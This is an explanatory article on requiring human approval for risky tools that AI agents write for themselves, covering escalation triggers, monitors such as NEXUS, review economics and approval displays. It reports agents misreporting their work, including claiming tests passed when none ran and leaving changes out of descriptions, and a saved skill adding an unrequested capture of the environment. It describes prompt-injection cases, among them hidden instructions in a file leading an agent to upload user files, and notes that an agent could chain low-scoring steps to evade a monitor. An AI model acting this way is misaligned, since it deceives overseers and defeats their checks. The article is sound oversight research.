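# Human approval of high-risk tools written by AI agents

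## How AI agents come to write their own tools

Human approval of AI-generated tools is a safety practice for AI agents that write software while they work. When an agent writes code that would do more than its operator allows, the system blocks the code until a person decides whether it may run. The practice is similar to the more familiar one of approving an agent's commands one at a time, but it is harder because the code remains after the task ends and the agent can run it again.

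An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. By itself the model only produces text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold passes the model a task, carries out the action the model requests, returns the result, and repeats this until the task is over. A tool is code that the model can call, for instance to search a folder or query a database. Human programmers usually write the tools in advance. An AI-generated tool is one that the agent writes during its work and can then run, often repeatedly.

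Operators commonly use sandboxes and permission prompts to limit what an agent can do. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems code can reach, so a faulty script damages only what is inside. A permission prompt is a request, shown while the agent works, for the user to allow one action. For example, when the agent is about to delete a folder with a shell command, the program waits until the user allows or refuses it.

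In a hypothetical case, an agent maintains a web shop, and its operator allows it only to read data and write in its own workspace. When the order database becomes slow, the agent writes `archive_old_orders`, a 150-line Python tool meant to run every night, which copies old orders to cloud storage and deletes them from the live database. Both the copying and the deleting exceed the permitted risk, which is the limit the operator has set in advance on what a tool may do without human approval. The system should then escalate the tool, which means stopping it and sending it to a person, the reviewer, who decides whether to approve it.

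### From a missing tool to a stored one

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) established the approach with an agent that played Minecraft by writing small programs and keeping the ones that worked. Alita, a general-purpose agent from 2025, starts with very little. *Phronix* (2026) describes it as building, refining and reusing its own tools.

*OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system of this kind, a development kit that other people use to build agents. The agent first looks through its existing tools, which are stored in folders with a short summary at each level. If none fits the task, it begins creating a new one. The agent in the web shop, for example, would find tools that read the order table but none that moves anything out of it.

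The agent then writes the code, as a Python module or a command-line script, along with metadata that includes a description of the tool, its interface (inputs and outputs) and the other software it depends on. Because the same model writes the code and the description, another agent or a reviewer who later relies on the description is relying on the model's own account of its work.

The next step is testing, which varies between systems. Voyager ran each new program in the game, fed errors back to the model for up to four rounds, and stored the program only after a second instance of GPT-4 had judged the task complete. In OpenSage, the runtime, which executes everything in the kit, validates the tool's metadata and then registers the tool so that the agent can call it. Li and colleagues describe no required test of the code itself before registration, and no human approval. An agent may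 well try out its code first, and a reviewer can learn a lot from a trial run, but the design leaves this to the model.

After registration, the tool stays in the tool library, where the agent keeps tools for later use. OpenSage gives each set of tools its own container, a type of sandbox that holds the packages the tools need, and connects the containers through a shared workspace. This keeps tools with conflicting requirements apart and protects the agent's own environment. It would not protect the shop, because once `archive_old_orders` has the password to the live database, it can delete orders from inside any container.

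On later tasks, the agent searches the library and can call, inspect or change the tools it finds. Slow tools run in the background while the agent does other work. Li and colleagues ran their agent on 300 tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known security flaws in real C and C++ programs. It wrote 39 tools, including some that generate test files in particular formats. The agent solved markedly fewer tasks when a bare command line replaced the whole tool system. That comparison also removed a ready-made kit of analysis tools, so it does not show how much the self-written tools contributed.

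How long a tool lasts depends on the system, and an approval has to cover more when the tool lasts longer. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which mostly reuses its tools in later steps of the same task. *Phronix* keeps tools in a store that carries over from one task to the next.

### Why approving a tool differs from approving a command

A person answering a permission prompt decides whether one command may run once, and can see its actual file names and the situation in which it will run. Approving a tool such as `archive_old_orders` allows it to be run repeatedly, and the reviewer must decide without seeing the inputs or circumstances of each future run.

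*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting an ordinary agent clears away a compromise, but in an agent that modifies itself, the harm can survive inside a newly created tool. A case study in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) involves a saved skill, which is a written procedure and not callable code. The coding agent Claude Code, running the model MiniMax-M2.7, applied a skill for registering software containers in a new session. The skill helped it complete the task but also added a capture of its environment that the prompt had never requested. This is a single case, but a stored tool could carry an extra step into later sessions in the same way, and the step is easy to overlook when the task goes better than before.

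The tool also runs on inputs that nobody has seen. When it is approved, all the old orders in the shop may be closed. Months later, one of them may have an open refund, or the cloud connection may fail halfway through copying and the tool may delete the orders anyway. The original approval still covers these runs because the tool's code hasn't changed.

Agents also combine tools. Voyager's instructions told the model that its functions would become parts of more complex ones. When Wang and colleagues gave the finished library to a different agent, AutoGPT, it solved three of four test tasks at least once. Without the library, it had failed all four every time. In OpenSage, an agent can create sub-agents and give them tools. Li and colleagues record one sub-agent, created only to read code, that also received a debugger and other tools for running programs, though no harm followed. In the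 web shop, suppose a second tool imports orders from a partner and garbles their dates. That is only a nuisance by itself, but if the library also contains `archive_old_orders`, that tool will delete new orders whose garbled dates make them look old.

It helps to separate approving a tool's creation, which lets the code into the library, from approving a use, which lets the code run now on particular inputs. A reviewer could admit `archive_old_orders` and still want to see the list of orders before each night's deletion, or could let it run each night without review because the code handles failures well. Asking every night contributes to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar requests.

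### How often the tools are flawed

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested tool creation and reuse together. They built an agent on Alita's design principles and gave it 25 pairs of tasks, each pair aimed at a different kind of security weakness. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive file into a given folder. The second looked similar but could contain a trap, such as an archive holding a file with the path `../etc/passwd`, which would make a careless tool write outside the folder. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each second task safe or unsafe and attributed each unsafe result either to a flaw in the tool or to the agent using a sound tool unsafely, typically by skipping a check.

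| Model | Unsafe overall | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |

The average is 65.5%. The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is GPT-4o's score, the worst of the eight. Each model faced only 25 cases, so a single case moves a score by four points and the ranking means little. The model that scored best also served as the judge, so its result calls for some caution. The researchers aimed every pair at a known weakness, so agents presumably go wrong less often in ordinary work.

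On average, flawed tools account for 34.5 points of the 65.5 and unsafe use of sound tools for the other 31, so a reviewer who caught every flawed tool at creation would still have let through nearly half of the unsafe runs. In one of the additional cases that the researchers wrote by hand, for example, an agent made a tool that removes personal details from customer data, using a fixed list such as name and phone number. It later used the same tool on medical data, where the ages and postcodes left behind can identify a patient. Shao and colleagues propose scanning the code before a tool enters the library and having a model judge the tool afresh when the agent reuses it in a new context. They did not test either check.

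Agents may also build tools from public code, and in one study they were poor at rejecting code that was malicious. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular projects, 371 samples in all, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most careful model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%, but it still failed to refuse almost a third of the time.

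Instructions did not prevent flaws in new code either. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes guardrail tools, small programs that check whether another agent's planned action is dangerous. The prompt listed ten classes of weakness to avoid, including openings for malicious commands and the storage of sensitive information as plain text. On average, more than 20% of the tools that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o wrote still had such a weakness, and the share reached 50% for GPT-4o on tasks with internet-connected devices.

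Four security researchers who had not worked on the system checked the model's judgements by inspecting random samples of tools without knowing its verdicts. They found flaws in 86 of 360 tools. An AI reviewer then repairs the system's flawed tools in up to three rounds and discards those that still fail. Among another 360 tools sampled after this step, the researchers found 26 with flaws, which is a large improvement but still about one tool in fourteen.

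A tool can also be free of security holes but give wrong answers. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) saved every tool that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote during sessions of data-processing and numerical tasks. The sessions used three procedures for creating tools, some with more checking than others. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then tested each tool at its intended job on 10 to 22 inputs that the model had never seen. Of 222 tools, 215 got none of the inputs right. The tests were possible to pass, since hand-written tools and a few of the model's own got every input right. Many of the failing tools ran without an error and returned a wrong answer.

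Nothing during the sessions exposed this, because the checks covered only the answers to tasks, not the tools. An agent tends to fit a tool to the example it is working on, and the check then uses that same example. The tool stays in the library, where later tasks can come to depend on it. In the main runs with Haiku, about two thirds of the calls to existing tools came in tasks that failed. But an agent that wrote no tools failed at a similar rate, so bad tools explain only part of the failures.

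The figure of 215 out of 222 is not a general rate. Haiku failed about two thirds of its tasks in any case, and some of them involved unfamiliar binary formats. The models in all these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may write better tools. But Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also report a session in which a larger model, Claude Sonnet, passed 95% of its tasks while relying on a decoding tool that got none of the unseen inputs right. That tool scored 50% on the tests the agent had written for it. If the web shop's agent reports that `archive_old_orders` worked on the first batch of orders, the reviewer has learned very little about whether it will work on the second.

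## When a tool should be sent to a person

An agent's report that its tool works is weak evidence, so the agent should not decide alone whether the tool needs review. The system needs a trigger, a test that detects when a tool exceeds the permitted risk.

### What permitted risk means

Defining permitted risk starts with a list of effects that a tool may have without approval. The list covers which data the tool may read, where it may write, which servers it may contact and whether it may do anything irreversible.

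An operator can also set a limit on expected harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Expected harm is the product of the two, so a 1% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected harm of $1,000.

A tool exceeds the permitted risk if any input it accepts could make it cause an effect outside the list, or if its expected harm is above the ceiling. The definition must include every input because an approval covers every later run. `archive_old_orders` exceeds the permitted risk every time it runs. A tool that deletes temporary files from any folder it is given exceeds the permitted risk only when the folder is outside the workspace, but it still needs approval unless its code refuses such folders.

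No program can work out everything that an arbitrary piece of code might do, so every trigger for human review relies on an estimate. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45. Although these reviewers were simulated, the gap is a good reason to write down when a tool needs human review.

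Small risks also add up across tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that an organisation set a risk budget, which is the expected number of rule-breaking tasks it will tolerate at any moment across all its agents. If 200 tools are running and each has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule, there will be one violation on average, even though each tool looks safe by itself.

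### Ways to detect that a tool exceeds the limit

The simplest way to decide when a tool needs a person's approval is a fixed rule. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's agent CUGA applies such rules to code it has just written. CUGA scans the code and pauses for a person's approval if the code calls a tool that the operator has listed as sensitive. In the demonstration, an attacker rewords a harmful request to get past an earlier filter, and the agent writes code that would delete a database, but the scan stops the code before it runs. Shlomov and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent completed but did not measure how many dangerous calls the scan missed.

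A scan like this would catch `archive_old_orders` if the tool deletes orders through a listed function. If it deletes them through a general database query function, the operator would have to list that function, and the rule would then stop harmless reads too. Broad categories can also stop harmless tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic handling for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain ones. Every AI-generated tool is novel when the agent first writes it, so that criterion alone would send all of them to a person.

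A system can also run code in a sandbox and ask a person only when the code tries to cross the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. The sandbox lets code change files only in the working directory and connect only to approved servers. These limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts, so they would cover a newly written tool. However, the drop in the number of prompts doesn't show whether the remaining ones were the ones that mattered.

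In the web shop, the sandbox would stop `archive_old_orders` when it first contacts the cloud storage server, if that server is not on the approved list. It might not stop the deletion, because the agent needs the database server to read orders and a network boundary does not distinguish reading from deleting. The operator can prevent the deletion by giving the agent a read-only database account.

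An outside party reported a similar gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went through Anthropic's own server, which was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use everything reachable through it.

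A tool could also be sent to a person when the agent is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent with accurate confidence should escalate when its chance of being wrong is greater than the loss from escalating divided by the loss from an error. If an error is 500 times as bad as a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.8% sure.

In one study, eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. They overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was close to the truth only because estimates up to 38 points too low in some conditions offset estimates up to 27 points too high in others. Some models preferred to act even when their predictions were little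 better than a coin toss, while others mostly escalated even when they were over 90% accurate.

Training greatly improved escalation decisions. One small model's decisions became nearly perfect when the prompt told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but it scored about 84% without that information. An agent that has just written a tool rarely has such a figure. Doubt is also the wrong test for sending some tools to a person, because an agent can be quite sure, and correct, that `archive_old_orders` will delete the orders.

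### What current products do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, including coding agents, agents that operate a computer and business platforms. It draws on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Fifteen of the systems ask for approval while the agent is working, 16 let people limit what the agent can reach, and 14 let people write rules for it. Most combine several of these.

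The survey gives examples of each trigger, but no count of how many systems use it.

| Trigger for asking a person | Examples |
|---|---|
| Any action, by default | Claude Code's default mode, Gemini CLI's restricted mode |
| Crossing a sandbox boundary | Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode, Claude Code with its sandbox on |
| High estimated risk | Cursor |
| Match with a known dangerous pattern | Claude Code's list of blocked commands |
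| Rules set by the user | Claude Code, Copilot CLI |
| Low confidence of the agent | Microsoft Agent Framework |

These triggers mostly apply to single commands and calls, and the survey has no separate category for tools the agent writes itself. A rule that inspects only the command could miss a deletion when the agent runs `archive_old_orders`, because the command may contain only the name of a Python file and the code that deletes the orders is inside that file.

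Wang and colleagues also point to RTBAS, a research system that requires approval only for actions it classifies as risky. It stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but they found no product that had adopted it.

### NEXUS, a trigger that combines rules with a score

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a monitor that checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. For each step, the plan lists the tool, inputs, required permissions, estimated cost, the kind of system affected, and whether the step is irreversible or touches sensitive data.

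Nine fixed rules check the plan for missing permissions, irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, network access, overspending, suspicious patterns, insecure settings, operations on very broad sets of files or data, and privileged actions driven by untrusted input. A separate inspector searches the inputs for passwords, sensitive file paths and database tables, and suspicious web addresses. Each problem has a severity of low, medium, high or critical.

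NEXUS also gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The regression uses nine features, including the number of steps, the number of steps that involve a database, and whether any step deletes something. Hossain and colleagues then calibrated the score so that about 70% of plans with a score of 0.7 should be unsafe.

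NEXUS goes through the following conditions from top to bottom and applies the first that matches.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block |
| One critical problem, score of 0.75 or more | Block |
| One critical problem, score below 0.75 | Ask a person |
| A high-severity problem | Ask a person |
| A medium-severity problem | Return the plan for revision |
| None of these, score of 0.70 or more | Ask a person |
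| Anything else | Allow |

People therefore review plans in the middle of the range, while NEXUS blocks the worst ones without asking anyone. Suppose the agent submits `archive_old_orders` as two steps, an upload and a deletion. The deletion lacks permission and is irreversible. If both problems count as critical, NEXUS blocks the tool, even if the shop's owner would have wanted it. If only one does and the score is below 0.75, NEXUS sends the tool to the owner.

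On 128 test plans that the researchers generated from templates, NEXUS stopped 97 of 103 unsafe plans and allowed 24 of 25 safe ones. The fixed rules alone did equally well at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. Adding the score moved 35 plans from "ask a person" to "block", correctly in every case, so the reviewer didn't have to decide on them.

NEXUS did worse on a harder set of 200 plans written without reference to the rules' vocabulary. Hossain and colleagues report that it allowed 21.2% of the unsafe plans, but their breakdown of the decisions gives 23 of 165, or about 14%. It also stopped 16 of the 35 safe plans and chose revision for none of the 40 plans that needed it. GPT-4o, acting as an automated reviewer, was more accurate on the same set but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS took a fraction of a millisecond.

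NEXUS can also track what happens across a session, including the sensitive items the agent has seen, the permissions it has accumulated, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total spending. In one test session, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then sends the contents to an outside address. The last step looks like an ordinary network request by itself. Tracking the session raised the number of unsafe moments like this one that NEXUS caught from none to all 95, with no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The researchers wrote these sessions themselves, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed but not how it would do on real work.

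For AI-generated tools, the main difficulty is getting an accurate description of each step. NEXUS currently supports seven tools, and someone has to specify the permissions and side effects of each new one. If an agent writes a new tool and also describes it, it could wrongly label `archive_old_orders` as a tool that only reads the database, and the rules would not flag it. The system would have to derive the description from the code or from a trial run instead.

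### When review is worth its cost

A trigger also needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what a review achieves. Let p be the chance that a tool is harmful, L the loss if a harmful tool runs, and B the benefit of a harmless one. The reviewer refuses a share d of harmful tools (the detection rate) and a share f of harmless tools (the false-rejection rate). Each review costs c.

Without review, the expected loss is p × L. A review prevents the share d of that loss. It costs c, and it also sacrifices some useful tools, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × f × B. Review therefore pays when

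p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

Suppose a tool has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, a review costs $200, and the reviewer never refuses a harmless tool. Studies have found detection rates of 13.6% (see "What makes an approval meaningful") and 75.8% (see "What the reviewer needs to see"). At 13.6%, a review prevents $136 in losses on average, which is less than it costs. At 75.8%, it prevents $758. The break-even detection rate is 20%.

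False rejections can make review less worthwhile. If the tool would be worth $5,000 and the reviewer refuses 10% of harmless tools, those rejections cost another $495 per review on average. The better reviewer then produces a net gain of only $63.

The formula also gives the lowest chance of harm at which a tool should go to a person. When f is zero, this threshold is c ÷ (d × L), or about 1.5% for the weaker reviewer and 0.26% for the stronger one, so an organisation with weak reviewers should send them fewer tools. Tools below the threshold may still be unsafe to run. A tool with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss has an expected loss of $1,000 whether or not a useful reviewer is available. If its benefit is smaller than that, the operator should block it or restrict what it can reach.

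For a stored tool, p has to cover all the runs the approval allows. If `archive_old_orders` has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying orders each night, and the nights are independent, the chance over a year is about 3.6%. That yearly risk would justify a $200 review by either reviewer, but the risk from a single run would not.

A lower threshold sends reviewers more actions, which can cause approval fatigue and reduce the detection rate. Turan simulated reviewers who are perfect for their first 25 reviews and then get steadily worse. When the system sent them every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent them 64% of the actions. Both figures are high because the test actions were deliberately difficult. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire this way, so it shows how a lower threshold could let more dangerous actions through, but not which threshold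 is best for real reviewers.

If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of tools, the riskiest ones are not always the best to send them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which studies when a classifier should hand cases to a person, shows that total loss is lowest when people get the cases where review reduces loss the most, after accounting for the effort of review and reviewers' errors. A very risky tool that reviewers can't understand may be a poor use of their time, and the operator would do better to block it.

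Unreviewed tools can also build on one another's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by increasing the harm from each unreviewed action as the share of unreviewed actions grows. In one example, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of all actions, even though the basic harm per action is only about a third of the cost of a review. Without the compounding effect, no actions should be reviewed. The model assumes that review prevents all harm, which makes review look better than it is.

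### Harmful tools that stay below the threshold

A threshold on individual tools can miss harm from using them together. Suppose the web shop's operator also allows uploads to a supplier's server. One tool saves customer addresses to a file in the workspace, and another sends a chosen workspace file to the supplier. Each is within the permitted risk, but together they can send every customer's address to another company.

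Kaptein and colleagues argue that the system should judge each action by what came before it. Their example is a database read, which is harmless alone but may be part of a data leak if an external email follows. In their framework, a rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes, and relevant facts about the organisation's other agents. It returns the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it treats every permitted upload alike.

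One of their rules scores an external transfer by dividing the sensitivity of the most sensitive data accessed so far by the highest sensitivity level. If the agent in the shop has read only stock levels, rated 1 out of 10, an upload scores 0.1. If it has read customer addresses, rated 8, the same upload scores 0.8, and the system can stop it and ask a person. This check has to happen when the agent uses the tool, because there is no history to examine when the tool is created.

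The framework combines the rules by calculating the chance that the action breaks at least one of them. This catches actions that raise several moderate concerns, but it can also produce false alarms. If each of twenty rules has a 5% chance of being broken, the combined chance is 64%. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and they acknowledge that the scores in their software rate severity and have not yet been tested against actual violations.

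A single tool can also perform a whole sequence of actions. If one script reads the customer table and emails it to someone, a monitor that treats the script as a single step can't detect the read and the email separately. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running generated code in a sandbox that reports each system call (a request from the program to the operating system) as a separate step.

A trigger that examines only new code also misses dangerous inputs to an approved tool. For example, if the owner approves `archive_old_orders` after seeing it run with a cutoff of two years, the agent could later call it with a cutoff of zero days and remove every order in the shop. The approval should therefore limit the inputs, such as by setting a minimum cutoff of one year and a maximum number of orders per night, and the system should send any call outside those limits to a person.

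Checks on inputs are sometimes wrong too. The inspector in NEXUS flagged a harmless clean-up job because a file path contained `/tmp/`, the usual folder for temporary files. Limits written for one tool can be more precise than a general list of suspicious words, but someone has to write them for each tool.

The hardest case is a harmful tool that the scorer rates as safe, because no reviewer sees it. If NEXUS sends 97 of 103 harmful tools to a reviewer who catches 75.8% of them, the two together catch about 71% of the harmful tools. If NEXUS misses 21.2%, as Hossain and colleagues report for the harder plans, the combined rate falls to about 60%.

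Some of these misses are unrelated to the threshold. Hossain and colleagues also tested NEXUS on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that often use the same tools. Only about half of the requests it flagged were harmful, which is about what guessing would achieve, since half of the set was harmful. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to choose steps that each score low but together achieve something prohibited.

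An operator can look for harmful tools it missed by sending reviewers a random sample of those that scored as safe. Estimating rare harm requires a large sample. If reviewers examine 100 such tools and find nothing wrong, the true share of harmful tools could still be about 3%, or 4% if the reviewers detect only 75.8% of them. In the $100,000 example, review by those reviewers is worth its cost whenever the chance of harm is above 0.26%. To show with 95% confidence that the share of harmful tools among those left unreviewed is below that level, they would have to examine about 1,500 tools without finding a harmful one, at a cost of $300,000.

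## What the reviewer needs to see

A review prevents harm only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful tool, which depends a good deal on what the system shows them. The escalation package is everything the reviewer sees when the system escalates a tool. For `archive_old_orders`, it could be a one-line request to run the tool, all 150 lines of code, or a page describing what the code would do to the shop. In an experiment that compared short and full displays, reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the shortest display and 24% with the best one.

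### The contents of an escalation package

A complete package answers ten questions.

| Item | Question it answers | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request and restrictions | What did the user ask for, and what did they rule out? | The user's own words |
| Reason for a new tool | Why could no existing tool do the job? | The agent, plus a record of its search |
| Code and version | What exactly would run? | The system |
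| Permissions | What could the tool reach? | The system |
| Rule or score exceeded | Why did the system stop the tool? | The system |
| Consequences | What would change if the tool ran? | A trial run and the code |
| Reversibility | Could someone undo the change, and until when? | Backup and storage settings |
| Test results | What has worked, and on which inputs? | A record of the tests |
| Unknowns | What has nobody checked? | Gaps in the tests and records |
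| Safer alternatives | What else might solve the problem? | The agent or an automated reviewer |

The reviewer should see the original request word for word. Suppose the shop's owner asked for a faster order page and added that the refund history must stay. If the agent shortens this to "improve order page performance", it drops the requirement that the tool might violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also puts the original goal, verbatim, first in its list of what to hand to a person. The list also includes the agent's suggested next steps, labeled as suggestions.

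The reviewer needs to see why the agent wants a new tool, because the agent may have overlooked a less powerful way to do the job. For example, an agent that wants to clear old orders from the order page doesn't need a tool that deletes them if the library already has one that hides them.

The package needs the exact code and a version identifier that ties the decision to it. But people who read code carefully don't always look as carefully at what it is allowed to do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The reviewer of `archive_old_orders` might study its loops and barely notice which database account it requests, so the permissions should be next to the code.

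The rule that stopped the tool shows the reviewer which code to check first. For example, "Deletes rows from the live database" points to particular lines. A risk score of 0.72 doesn't, so a package with a score should also list what raised it.

People's approval decisions depend strongly on an action's consequences and whether it can be undone. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permission requests they get from agents. In the survey, 81.3% were more likely to agree when the request had a clearly limited scope, 69.2% were less likely to agree to delete files, and 67.3% were less likely to agree when the request did not fit the task. These findings are self-reported and concern single requests. With a new tool, facts such as its scope and whether it deletes files may be hard to see in the code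 or absent from it, so the system has to find them, for example by running the tool in a sandbox first. Caper, a system described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), does this for shell commands.

Without alternatives, the shop owner has to choose between the tool and a slow database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every escalation list the available options, who owns the decision, why automation could not make it, and what work is on hold.

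### Records and the agent's own account

The package should label which of these items come from the system's records and which come only from the agent. Developers vary in how much they trust what agents say. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

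Agents usually describe their code accurately. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written summary. An automatic measure found a clear mismatch in 1.7%. The true share may be higher, because the measure missed almost half of the mismatches people identified in a test sample.

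The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Omissions are the greater danger for a reviewer of new tools. If the agent claims a safety check that doesn't exist, the reviewer can look for it in the code, but nothing in the description prompts them to look for a deletion the agent didn't mention.

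Agents also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. In one case from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported that all tests passed when it had run none, and its log contained only file reads and text searches.

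A report can also be based on real work but overstate what it showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried to start it. The label "tested" would have been accurate but misleading, so the package should state what the agent ran and what happened.

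The record has to come from something the agent does not control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose log lists three emails, while the gateway that all outgoing mail passes through recorded four. Anyone who reads only the agent's log can't discover the missing one. For `archive_old_orders`, the database can count the orders deleted, and the cloud storage service can count the orders received.

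Records also need enough detail to show what the tool did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a log entry for a database call is of little use without the query and the data it returned. An entry that says only "The tool called the database" could describe reading one order or deleting all of them.

The package should still include the agent's account, since no record can show why the agent thought a tool was necessary. The system can put evidence beside that account, such as the agent's searches of the tool library before it began writing the tool.

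### Test results and what they leave out

People easily mistake a passed test for proof that code is correct. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

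Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did more than run the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often reran an existing example or asked the agent to review its own work. Only 35 cases included targeted checks whose results could have exposed the defect.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to notice that nobody had tried a refund.

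This is the reason to list unknowns separately. A reviewer who reads "no test included an order with a refund" can see what to test next, whereas "six tests passed" gives them nothing to act on. Dissanayake and colleagues propose highlighting untested requirements this way, but they did not try it. The tasks were small and the researchers planted the defects, but reviewing a new tool is similar because a person also has to judge code that an agent has just written and tested.

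### An experiment with four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the display affects reviewers' decisions. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The request is unsafe because the agent put the invoice rows in the file several steps earlier, which a normal approval prompt doesn't show.

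The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. The first interface, a conventional prompt, showed only a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action.

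| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. More information accounts for 22.5 of those points, and better arrangement of the same facts accounts for the other 8.3. The effect of the arrangement is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the arrangement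 helped at all. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered it in advance.

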